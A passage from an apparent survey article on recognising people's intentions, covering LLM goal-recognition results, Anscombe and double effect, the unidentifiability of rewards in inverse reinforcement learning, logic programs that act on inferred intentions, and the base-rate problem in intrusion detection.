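| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS appears to be well ahead of the landmark method at 10 per cent, but it listed about five goals at a time. A program that picked that many at random would include the right one about 40 per cent of the time. If it picked only as many as the landmark method listed, it would include the right one about 12 per cent of the time.

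Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models rely on prior knowledge and do not accumulate evidence. They argue that prior knowledge can give a model reasonable accuracy when it has seen very few actions, but that only a model that takes in each new action will improve from there. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with all the actions as with a tenth of them. Outside the campus problems, which had only two candidate goals and which it always got right, its accuracy fell from about 42 per cent with a tenth of the actions to 39 per cent with all of them. It fell even though the agent has already reached its goal by the last action, so a model that sees every action only has to work out the final state.

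There is good evidence that GPT-4o fails to keep track of a long series of actions. The evidence that it relies on prior knowledge is weaker, since its training data should not favour one arrangement of lettered blocks over another. It also listed fewer goals as it was given more actions, which doubled its precision, so it was using some of the information in them.

GPT-OSS also wrote much more per problem, about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had little chance to reason in writing before giving its scores, because the prompt asked for the explanation last. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately and don't know whether reversing it would help.

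The prompt also left out the fact that some actions might be missing. In one problem, Qwen responded that the sequence was impossible because the listed actions could not follow one another, and it gave no answer. It often returned nothing at all, so its low scores are partly due to missing answers.

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time of the experiments. Nobody appears to have published the same test on newer models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

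Later work uses the language model for a narrower task. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did. A robot uses the resulting probabilities to decide what to do and say. Other systems combine language models with inverse planning, but *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that two of them, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume that people's goals and beliefs are about where objects are in a home.

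### Other people, other goals

Records of behaviour may be plentiful, but few include the person's goal. Blaylock (2005) had to generate two datasets because plan recognition researchers had so little data. Researchers can know people's goals by assigning them tasks, as they did for the Linux records, but people may behave differently when they choose their own goals.

A program can also learn the wrong base rate. In the example of the man at the gate, the probability of burglary was 80 per cent, assuming that one in 100 people who linger outside houses is a burglar. A classifier trained on equal numbers of burglars and friends would put it at 99.8 per cent unless somebody corrected for the difference in base rates.

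In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) argue that classifiers also become too confident too early, because their training rewards them for putting all the probability on one goal. WoRD instead learns from recorded paths how people or vehicles move towards a given place. It then measures how well the observed path fits each possible destination and applies Bayes' rule. In tests that included pedestrians at junctions and vehicles at roundabouts, it treated several destinations as possible while the path still fitted them. Users can change the list of destinations without retraining it, but they have to train it in the place where they will use it.

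Unfamiliar goals are a bigger problem for a program that can only choose from a fixed list. GRNet, for instance, cannot handle facts or actions that were missing from its training data. Language models can avoid using a list by describing the intention in free text. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) applies this to recordings of what people do on a screen, but notes that the same recording can fit several motives. For example, the clicks are the same whether someone chooses a flight for its low price or its convenient departure time.

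A language model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. In one block problem, GPT-4o gave every goal the same score and explained that none mentioned block D, although several did. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues that a language model's verbal prediction doesn't expose an internal belief that researchers could change to see whether the answer changes. An engineer can find the faulty rule in a logic program, but has no comparable way to check whether GPT-4o scored the goals equally for the reason it gave.

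Some learned programs are easier to inspect. According to Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, DISC, a 2021 system, learns to classify sequences of observations with finite state machines, which are diagrams of states and the observations that lead from one to the next. It performed about as well as a neural network, and a person can follow how it reached its answer.

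## The case that actions do not determine an intention

All the approaches so far assume that an agent's actions, combined with some background knowledge, reveal what it is trying to achieve. Sceptics argue that the conclusions come mostly from the background knowledge. In their view, even someone who watched everything a man ever did might be unable to tell what he was trying to achieve. Some of their arguments are philosophical, and others are mathematical proofs.

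### One movement, several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the well-known example of a man who pumps drinking water into a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a state that is exterminating Jews, and the poisoner hopes that good men will replace them. The poisoner has told the man at the pump all of this.

Anscombe holds that one action can have several descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. In her example, a man moving his arm up and down is pumping water, poisoning a household and beating out a rhythm with the clicks of the pump. Her test is to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" as a request for his reasons. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay, applies the test to this example. If asked why he is poisoning the household, the man can answer that he wants good men in power, but if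 asked why he is beating out a rhythm, he will reply that he didn't realise he was. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

Three men could make exactly the same movements at the pump with different intentions:

| The man at the pump | Knows he is poisoning them | Intends to poison them |
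|---|---|---|
| has heard nothing about the poison | no | no |
| has heard, and carries on because he is paid to pump | yes | no |
| has heard, and wants the leaders dead | yes | yes |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the paid man poisons the household intentionally, though he doesn't intend or want to harm them. An observer therefore has to distinguish what someone knowingly does from what he is trying to achieve.

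Anscombe's book also suggests a way to tell the two men's intentions apart. Someone who pumps in order to kill can't keep that intention while accepting that pumping won't kill anyone. If both informed men learn that the poison has lost its strength, the paid man will carry on, but the other has no reason to. They differ in what they would do if the facts were different, which an observer can't see by watching them pump.

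Anscombe thought we can often see at once what someone is doing intentionally (Speaks, 2004, *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*). But she denied that an action is intentional because of some extra feature present when the agent performs it. If she was right, there is no such feature for a better camera to record. Speaks thinks her argument works only against physical features of the agent, such as muscle movements. An intention could therefore still be a mental state that causes the action, though a camera wouldn't record that state either.

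### Effects that an agent foresees but does not intend

The difference between the paid man and the one who wants the leaders dead matters in ethics. According to the principle of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bomber pilots, one who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve and another who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people with the same certainty, and if the target is in a crowded district, they could drop the same bombs on the same street.

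Philosophers often test the principle on cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people:

- Hank can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man.
- Ian can push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill the man and stop the trolley.
- Ned can divert it onto a loop that rejoins the main track. A heavy man on the loop would slow it down enough for the five to escape, but would die.

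In surveys, people tend to approve of what Hank does but not of what Ian and Ned do. The principle of double effect would explain this, because Hank's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, while Ian and Ned need the trolley to hit someone.

Hank and Ned make the same movement, so an observer has to look at the tracks to tell their plans apart. Even then, the observer can't be sure what Hank intends, because Hank might have a grudge against the man on the side track. To find out, the observer would need to know whether Hank would be relieved or disappointed if the man jumped clear.

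It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Ian could say that he needed only the man's body to stop the trolley, and that the death was a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

People's moral views also affect which intentions they attribute to others. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. For example, they may say that a man who diverts a trolley to save a rare flower intends to kill the workman on the other track, but that a man who diverts it to save five people does not. Programs that learn from examples labelled by people may therefore learn what the labellers disapprove of as well as what the agents intended.

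### Programs that judge trolley cases

*Modelling morality with prospective logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2009) presents logic programs that work out the consequences of each choice in trolley cases and select one according to the principle of double effect. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) adds probabilities, using the language P-log.

In their version of Hank's case, the five people may help one another off the track. Each gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone who gets help still dies with probability 0.4, and anyone who doesn't dies. Each therefore dies with probability 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54 deaths, which is less than the one death on the side track, so it chooses to watch. If people with help die with probability 0.6 instead, the result rises to 1.27 deaths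 and the program throws the switch.

This calculation counts only the outcome in which all five die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64, or 3.2, so a program whose goal was to minimise deaths would throw the switch in both cases.

Another program simulates a jury. A man has died on the track and witnesses saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw a push. If the bridge was slippery or Ian was running, he may have bumped into the man by accident. The program finds Ian guilty if the probability of an intentional push is above 0.95 and not guilty if it is below 0.6. Otherwise it waits for more evidence. The row with no evidence is calculated from the program's own figures.

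| Was Ian running? | Was the bridge slippery? | Probability of an intentional push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 | not guilty |
| unknown | yes | 0.29 | not guilty |
| unknown | unknown | just under 0.6 | not guilty |
| unknown | no | about 0.8 | none yet |
| no | no | 0.97 | guilty |

The program convicts Ian because its designers assumed that 97 per cent of pushes in such conditions are intentional. It also assumes that he pushed the man, who might have jumped or fallen. Even an intentional push doesn't establish what Ian wanted. In another of the paper's examples, he pushes the man hoping the man will land near a switch, survive and divert the trolley. Han and colleagues present the programs as a proof of principle and say that the jury example doesn't capture the full complexity of a court.

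### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The mathematical case concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward that the agent is maximising. A reward function gives a value to each situation, or to each action in it, and takes the place of a goal.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere qualifies for any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

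Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Their rule favours rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives, and rewards that are zero in most situations. The rule is sensible, but it comes from the observer and not from the behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, but people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The behaviour π, called a policy, specifies what the agent does in every situation:

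p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find its reward R. But for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Unless the planner is restricted in some way, the agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three accounts fit:

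| Account | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | takes the drink with the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | takes the drink with the lowest value |
| Rule-following | 0 | 0 | takes tea, whatever the values |

All three accounts predict that she will take tea tomorrow, but what a friend should bring her depends on which account is true. The friend should bring her tea if she is rational, coffee if she is anti-rational, and either one if she only follows a rule.

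The anti-rational account seems absurd, but choosing the simplest account doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. The anti-rational account is the rational one with the signs reversed in two places, so the two are almost the same length, and simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Every account must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that only specifies what she does. The rule-following account is that program plus a reward of zero, so it is close to the shortest possible, and the true account can at best roughly tie with it.

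The proof requires a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Someone could design a language that expresses the true account in a single character, but that would build the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true account of a real person is much longer than the rule-following one, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of what the people wanted would have to separate the effect of the digits from the value the people placed on each item.

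The same ambiguity can arise when no one is being perverse. In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is a rational way to pursue either.

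### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must share such assumptions.

Most recognition programs assume something about how people's actions relate to their goals. A planner that expects people to avoid waste will never consider that a woman who takes a cup of tea is anti-rational, meaning that she consistently acts against her own preferences. Nobody is likely to object to that, but the same assumption can lead to mistakes when people err in a consistent way. Suppose the woman takes whichever cup is nearest, and the tea is always nearest. An observer who assumes that she chooses well, apart from occasional random slips, will conclude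 that she prefers tea and will become more confident each morning she takes it.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data. Their proof doesn't rule this out, but it means that the assumptions can't come from behaviour alone.

### Watching the agent in different settings

The observer could test the woman's preference by swapping the cups. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an observer can learn by changing an agent's surroundings. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Square *y* may also be worth something to it, but the observer can't tell, because the agent goes to *x* either way. When the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*. The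 observer now knows that *y* has value and how it compares with *x*.

If the experimenter can arrange the surroundings in any way at all, a few settings are enough:

1. The experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best square. Repeating this finds the best square, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
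2. For every other square, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter halves the range of possible values each time.

The number of settings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of squares and the precision required. For 100 squares and a precision of 1 per cent, about 21 settings would be enough.

Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic version in which the experimenter could only build walls. Each simulated maze had 100 squares, with one worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points for at least one square. Estimates improved when the program could choose a series of mazes.

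These results hold only if the agent behaves optimally in every setting. An anti-rational agent with the opposite goal would make the same choices in all 21 settings, so no number of experiments would reveal the difference. Amin and Singh also exclude agents that value every square equally, since such agents may behave in any way.

Changing an agent's surroundings is therefore a good way to discover what a roughly rational agent wants, but not whether it is roughly rational. The observer must also be able to control the surroundings, as a psychologist can with a mouse's maze but a neighbour watching a man at a gate cannot.

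### Learning the agent's reasons, or asking for them

An observer may also know something about an agent's reasons before it acts. Han and Pereira include reasons in their network, where hunger makes a fox more likely to want food. Such knowledge can settle many ordinary cases. If the man at the pump has never heard of the poison, he can't intend to use it. But an observer can infer an intention from a reason only by assuming that agents with that reason usually form that intention. Han and Pereira supplied this assumption for the fox when they filled in the table. Two men at the pump may also have the same information and pay, while only one wants the leaders dead.

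Instead of inferring an intention from actions, an observer could ask about it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls a person's freely given word the best evidence of a desire. Without being told, nobody could work out that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Dennett also warns that language can make desires seem more precise than they are, since people often have to say something more specific than they had in mind.

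Answers can be wrong in other ways. Anscombe notes that "I was not aware I was doing that" may be a lie, and Speaks points out that people can deceive themselves about why they act. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An answer is also behaviour, so like other behaviour it fits more than one intention. An anti-rational woman who wanted people to know that she liked coffee would tell them she liked tea. To learn anything from an answer, the observer has to assume that the speaker is trying to tell the truth and is able to, which is usually a reasonable assumption about a friend but not about a burglar.

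The observer may be able to inspect how a program chooses. If Alice were a program, the observer might be able to tell from its code whether it called because of the cards or because of Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the parts of the code mean what their names suggest.

### Intention as the pattern that predicts best

In reply, Dennett questions whether there is anything more to find. An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. In his view these are objective, but an observer can discover them only by using the method and seeing how well it predicts.

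Assuming that a system has a goal can save much of the work of predicting what it will do. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) describes an imaginary chess computer made of about ten trillion cells in the Game of Life, a grid where each cell turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying this rule to every cell hundreds of thousands of times. The observer could instead assume that the computer is trying to win and look for a good move, which is far easier but may give the wrong prediction if the computer plays badly.

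The same advantage counts against the rule-following account of the woman with the tea. If the café's tea counter is closed but there is tea upstairs, a record of her past choices doesn't show what she will do. An observer who thinks she likes tea will expect her to go upstairs. However, prediction can't distinguish her from her anti-rational double, who would also go upstairs. Dennett excludes the double by telling observers to assume that people want things like food, comfort and survival, and to require a special explanation for strange or harmful desires. This is another assumption about what people are like, but its long record of successful predictions is a good reason to use it.

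Dennett also accepts that two observers can see different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors. If both could make money by betting on their predictions, there may be no basis for calling either pattern wrong. By the same reasoning, two observers could attribute different aims to a man, both predict his actions better than chance, and have nothing further to discover that would settle who is right. Sceptics could accept this, since it means that his actions do not always point to one true intention.

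### What the proofs leave open

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof knows what the person will do in every situation but doesn't know the person's goal. The proof therefore can't show that behaviour is unpredictable.

In practice, though, more evidence can resolve most uncertainty about intentions. A burglar, a man waiting for a friend and a man looking for his cat may all try the same gate, but they will probably do different things next. Watching them for longer can tell them apart, and so can a fact such as the friend's address. A guard who only wants to keep people out doesn't need to know why someone wants to get in, as long as the guard can predict that they will try.

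An observer who wants to help someone needs to know that person's goal. An account that predicts the person's actions perfectly can still get the goal wrong and lead the observer to bring the wrong drink, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without any assumptions about how people choose, whatever a helper does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour.

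Assigning blame also requires more than predicting what people will do. A court judging the men at the pump already knows what each of them did. To distinguish the man who pumped for pay from the one who wanted the leaders dead, it has to decide what each would have done if the water had been safe.

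## When a probable intention is enough to act on

An observer often has to act before it can be sure what someone intends. If a neighbour sees a man lingering outside a house and waits until he breaks a window, it is too late to prevent the burglary. But a neighbour who calls the police about everyone who lingers outside a house will mostly report innocent people. The neighbour has to decide what to do if the man is a burglar, and how probable that must be before doing it.

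### Turning an intention into a goal

Pereira and Han's Evolution Prospection is a logic program that makes decisions. It uses abduction to look for a set of actions that would achieve a goal, treating its own possible actions as the statements it may assume. In *Intention-based Decision Making with Evolution Prospection* (2011), Han and Pereira connected it to their intention recogniser through a test called "has_intention", which an intention passes if the recogniser ranks it as the agent's most likely one. A second version also reports the intention's probability.

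The program reaches a decision in five stages:

1. It chooses its goals. Its rules can make another agent's intention a reason to adopt a goal, such as helping a friend or stopping an opponent.
2. It lists the actions it could take. "Expectation" rules put an action on the list, and "counter-expectation" rules take it off. For example, coffee comes off the list late at night. Constraints rule out combinations, such as tea and coffee together.
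3. It applies preferences between actions. If John, a flatmate, intends to have tea, the program prefers making tea to making coffee.
4. It works out the consequences of each remaining solution and applies preferences between those consequences.
5. If it is looking more than one decision ahead, it compares whole sequences of decisions by where they lead.

In simplified form, the rules for friends and opponents are:

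```
goal(help(G))  :- friend(P),   has_intention(P, G).
goal(block(G)) :- opponent(P), has_intention(P, G).
```

Blocking an intention takes more knowledge than helping with it. A helper only has to make sure that one plan succeeds, while an opponent has to stop at least one action in every plan that would work, including every branch of a plan that depends on what happens along the way. A plan missing from the library may therefore not affect a helper, but it can cause an opponent to leave that plan unblocked. If the program can't block every plan, Han and Pereira want it to keep the losses as small as possible.

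### The crow's decision

Han and Pereira apply the program to the fable in which a fox wants a crow's cheese. After the fox praises the crow, his most probable intention is to get food, so the program adopts the goal of not losing the cheese. The crow can refuse to sing, or she can hide or eat the cheese and then sing.

If she looks only one step ahead, she prefers eating the cheese to hiding it, because someone might steal it from its hiding place. That leaves eating and refusing, and since she enjoys singing, she eats the cheese and sings.

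The answer changes if she knows that her children will be hungry later:

| What she does now | Food for the children | Pleasure of singing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sing | the cheese | no |
| Hides the cheese and sings | the cheese | yes |
| Eats the cheese and sings | she has to find some | yes |

She would rather have food ready than search for it, which rules out eating the cheese. She would also rather sing than not, which rules out refusing. She therefore hides the cheese and sings.

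This only works if the program compares the longer futures before applying her preference for eating. Otherwise, it would remove hiding from the list before it accounted for the children.

The crow risks little if she is wrong about the fox, but in another of Han and Pereira's examples, a general must decide whether to give up a city because of an intention he has inferred. An enemy is about to attack the city, and a third party seems to intend to attack the enemy the next day. Defending the city would save 5,000 people but use up the general's forces. Abandoning it would let him join the third party, which would raise his chance of winning the war from 0.01 to 0.9. He defends the city if he looks only one day ahead and abandons it if he looks two days ahead.

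The program treats the third party's intention as a fact once it passes the "has_intention" test. If the recogniser gave the attack a probability of only 40 per cent and every other intention a lower one, the general would still abandon the city. The program also compares futures only by the chance of winning, so the 5,000 people don't affect the comparison.

### Suggesting a drink

The elderly man looking around his living room shows how the program could help someone. Pereira and Han, in *Intention Recognition with Evolution Prospection and Causal Bayes Networks* (2011), give the full tables for an earlier version of his network, so its figures differ slightly from those of the noisy-OR version. The program knows whether the light and the television are on, and calculates what he is probably looking for:

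| Light | Television | Book | Drink | Remote control | Light switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| on | on | 0 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| off | on or off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is easy to check by hand. With both on, the tables give him a probability of 0.8 of wanting the remote control and 0.5 of wanting a drink, and they rule out a book. Multiplying the probability of each combination by the probability that it would make him look around gives:

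- both: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- only the remote control: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- only a drink: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- neither: about 0.001

These add up to 0.431. The first two include the remote control, so its posterior is 0.40/0.431, or 0.93. The first and third include a drink, so its posterior is 0.27/0.431, or 0.63.

Han and Pereira then suppose that the man wants a drink. A drink doesn't come first in any row of the table, so it would never pass the "has_intention" test there, but it can come first in other conditions. On days above 30 degrees, their rules make him more likely to be thirsty and less likely to want to read or watch television. With those changes and the television off, the probability is 0.72 for a drink and 0.55 for a book.

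The second row shows a more general problem with considering only the most likely intention. The man probably wants a drink, and there is a 56 per cent chance that he wants both a drink and the remote control. An assistant that did this would tell him where the remote control was but not mention a drink.

Once the program has the goal of suggesting a drink, it chooses among water, tea, coffee and juice. At six in the evening and 16 degrees, it may suggest any of them, or water along with coffee or juice. Han and Pereira score the pleasure of each drink as 3 for coffee, 2 for tea, 1 for juice and 0 for water, so the program suggests coffee, with or without water. If the man has high blood pressure or trouble sleeping, a counter-expectation removes coffee and the program suggests tea. It suggests juice at 35 degrees and tea at 8 degrees.

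If he has a health check the next day, the program looks further ahead and suggests tea or water, because coffee contains too much caffeine for an accurate result and juice too much sugar. At eight in the morning, however, it still suggests coffee, because a rule favoring coffee in the morning removes the other drinks before the program takes the health check into account. The crow's program avoided the equivalent mistake by postponing her preference for eating the cheese.

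Han and Pereira wrote the rules, chose the numbers and supplied the situations for these examples themselves. In their 2011 paper, they left real applications to future work. The examples show that one program can connect an inferred intention to a sensible response, but they are not trials and provide no evidence that elderly people would find its suggestions useful.

### What each mistake costs

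Choosing a response to the most likely intention ignores what happens if the guess is wrong. Suppose the neighbour can turn on an outside light, which would scare off a burglar. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a burglar, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the neighbour turns on the light, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the neighbour does nothing, it is p × C_miss. Acting is better when:

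p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the neighbour should turn on the light even if the man is probably innocent. With two candidate intentions, acting on the more likely one means using a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

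C_miss is only the loss that acting would have prevented. If turning on the light would scare off only half of all burglars, C_miss is 20 for a burglary that would cause a loss of 40. Different responses therefore have different thresholds. Suppose the police would prevent the full loss of 40, but calling them about an innocent man would cause a loss of 10. Calling them is better than turning on the light if the probability of burglary is above about 31 per cent. In the earlier example, the probability was 14 per cent after the man had watched the windows and 80 per cent after he had tried the latch, so the neighbour should turn on the light at the first point and call the police at the second.

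In *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007) built costs and benefits of this kind into the recogniser itself. They objected that earlier systems ignored unlikely hypotheses even when these mattered greatly to the observer. Their recogniser ranks hypotheses by expected utility, which combines each one's probability with its importance to the observer.

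Expected cost has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the probabilities being right. Han and Pereira, in *Intention-based Decision Making for Strategic Scenarios Dynamics via Computational Logic*, give an example in which a player chooses between two moves without knowing which of three moves the opponent will make. The table shows what the player would gain:

| Player's move | Opponent's first move (10%) | Second (40%) | Third (50%) | Expected gain | Worst result |
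|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 6 | 2.9 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

Move A has the higher expected gain, but B would be slightly better if the probability of the opponent's second move were 41 per cent instead of 40 and that of the third were 49 instead of 50. No intention recogniser is reliably accurate to one percentage point. A player who wants to avoid the worst result can choose B without knowing any of the probabilities. This rule is sensible for someone who must avoid a loss, but it would lead a neighbour to treat every passer-by as a burglar, however unlikely a burglary was.

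### When the intention is rare

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm when hostile people are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 99 per cent of hostile people and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 who are hostile and 9,999 of the 999,900 who aren't. The probability that a flagged person is hostile is therefore 99/10,098, or about 1 per cent.

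Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the same calculation for a medical test and applies the argument to computer security. Axelsson imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The table shows how often an alarm would be right:

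| Intrusions detected | False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Staff can trust an alarm almost as much when a detector misses nearly a third of intrusions, but a higher false-alarm rate makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests of intrusion detectors. Some detectors came close to meeting them, but several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

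The exact requirement depends on Axelsson's guess of two intrusions a day, which he admitted was subjective. If there were 200 a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough for two-thirds of alarms to be correct. The argument therefore applies only where intrusions are rare.

An observer should sometimes respond to an alarm even when it is probably false. Suppose each false alarm the observer responds to does 1 unit of harm. With the detector whose alarms are right 1 per cent of the time, responding to all 10,098 flagged people would do 9,999 units of harm. If each of the 99 misses does 20 units, ignoring everyone flagged would do 1,980, so ignoring them is better. If a miss does 200 units, ignoring them would do 19,800, so responding is better. Responding may be reasonable if it means a second look at someone's bag, but not if it means an arrest, because a false arrest does far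 more than 1 unit of harm.

The calculation also holds only if people keep responding properly however many false alarms they get. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He expected security staff to learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. Responding to every alarm can therefore lead to more misses later, and a threshold calculated for one person at a time doesn't account for them.

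### Asking the person

An observer can also ask the user what they intend. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected utility. LookOut therefore combined real intention recognition with decision making for one narrow intention, although Han and Pereira later wrote in their survey that nobody had yet built such a system.

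Suppose that asking incurs the same loss, *a*, whatever the answer, and that the person answers truthfully. Asking is better than doing nothing if p is above a/C_miss, and better than going ahead if p is below 1 − a/C_false. The observer should therefore ask when p is between these two values.

For the elderly man, suppose the penalty is 5 for an unwanted suggestion, 5 for failing to help and 1 for asking a question. The assistant should then ask about any intention with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. With the light and television on, it should tell him where the remote control is (probability 0.93) and ask whether he wants a drink (0.63). With the television off, it should ask about the book, the drink and the remote control, and would do better to cover all three with one question, "What are you looking for?" If the penalty for a question were 2.5 or more, asking would never be better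 than both making the suggestion and doing nothing.

How much harm a wrong decision does depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more by not getting help. LookOut let users specify how much they valued each outcome or set the two thresholds themselves. Anyone who sets a threshold directly still makes an implicit assumption about how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

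LookOut could also limit the damage from a wrong guess by doing less. If it couldn't identify the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to choose. It also waited before offering help, so that people had time to read the message. Horvitz had found that people took longer to turn to their calendar when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer after longer messages.

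LookOut's probabilities were probably too high at first, because Horvitz trained its classifier on about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't. If only a tenth of a user's real messages called for one, a message to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 would really have a probability of about 0.31, and LookOut might go ahead when it should have asked. It continued to learn from each user's own email, which could correct this over time. LookOut shows that the method can run in everyday software, but Horvitz doesn't report how often its guesses were right or whether it saved people time.

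### Waiting and gathering evidence

Asking is less useful with an opponent, who has a reason to lie. The observer can instead wait for more evidence, if it can still act when the evidence arrives. Han and Pereira object that ordinary burglar alarms respond to the last step of a break-in, such as breaking down the door, when it may be too late to protect anyone. They want a program to prepare as soon as an intrusion becomes likely enough, and to keep observing.

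*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from Axelsson's problem that acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting after an alarm before acting, and derives the waiting time that minimises the expected cost.

More evidence can help a great deal even when the intention is rare. If the 10,098 flagged people go through a second check with the same accuracy, it will flag 98 of the 99 hostile people and about 100 of the 9,999 others. Someone flagged twice therefore has about a 50 per cent probability of being hostile, and a third flag would raise it to 99 per cent. But this holds only if the checks make unrelated mistakes, and two checks for nervousness will mostly flag the same people.

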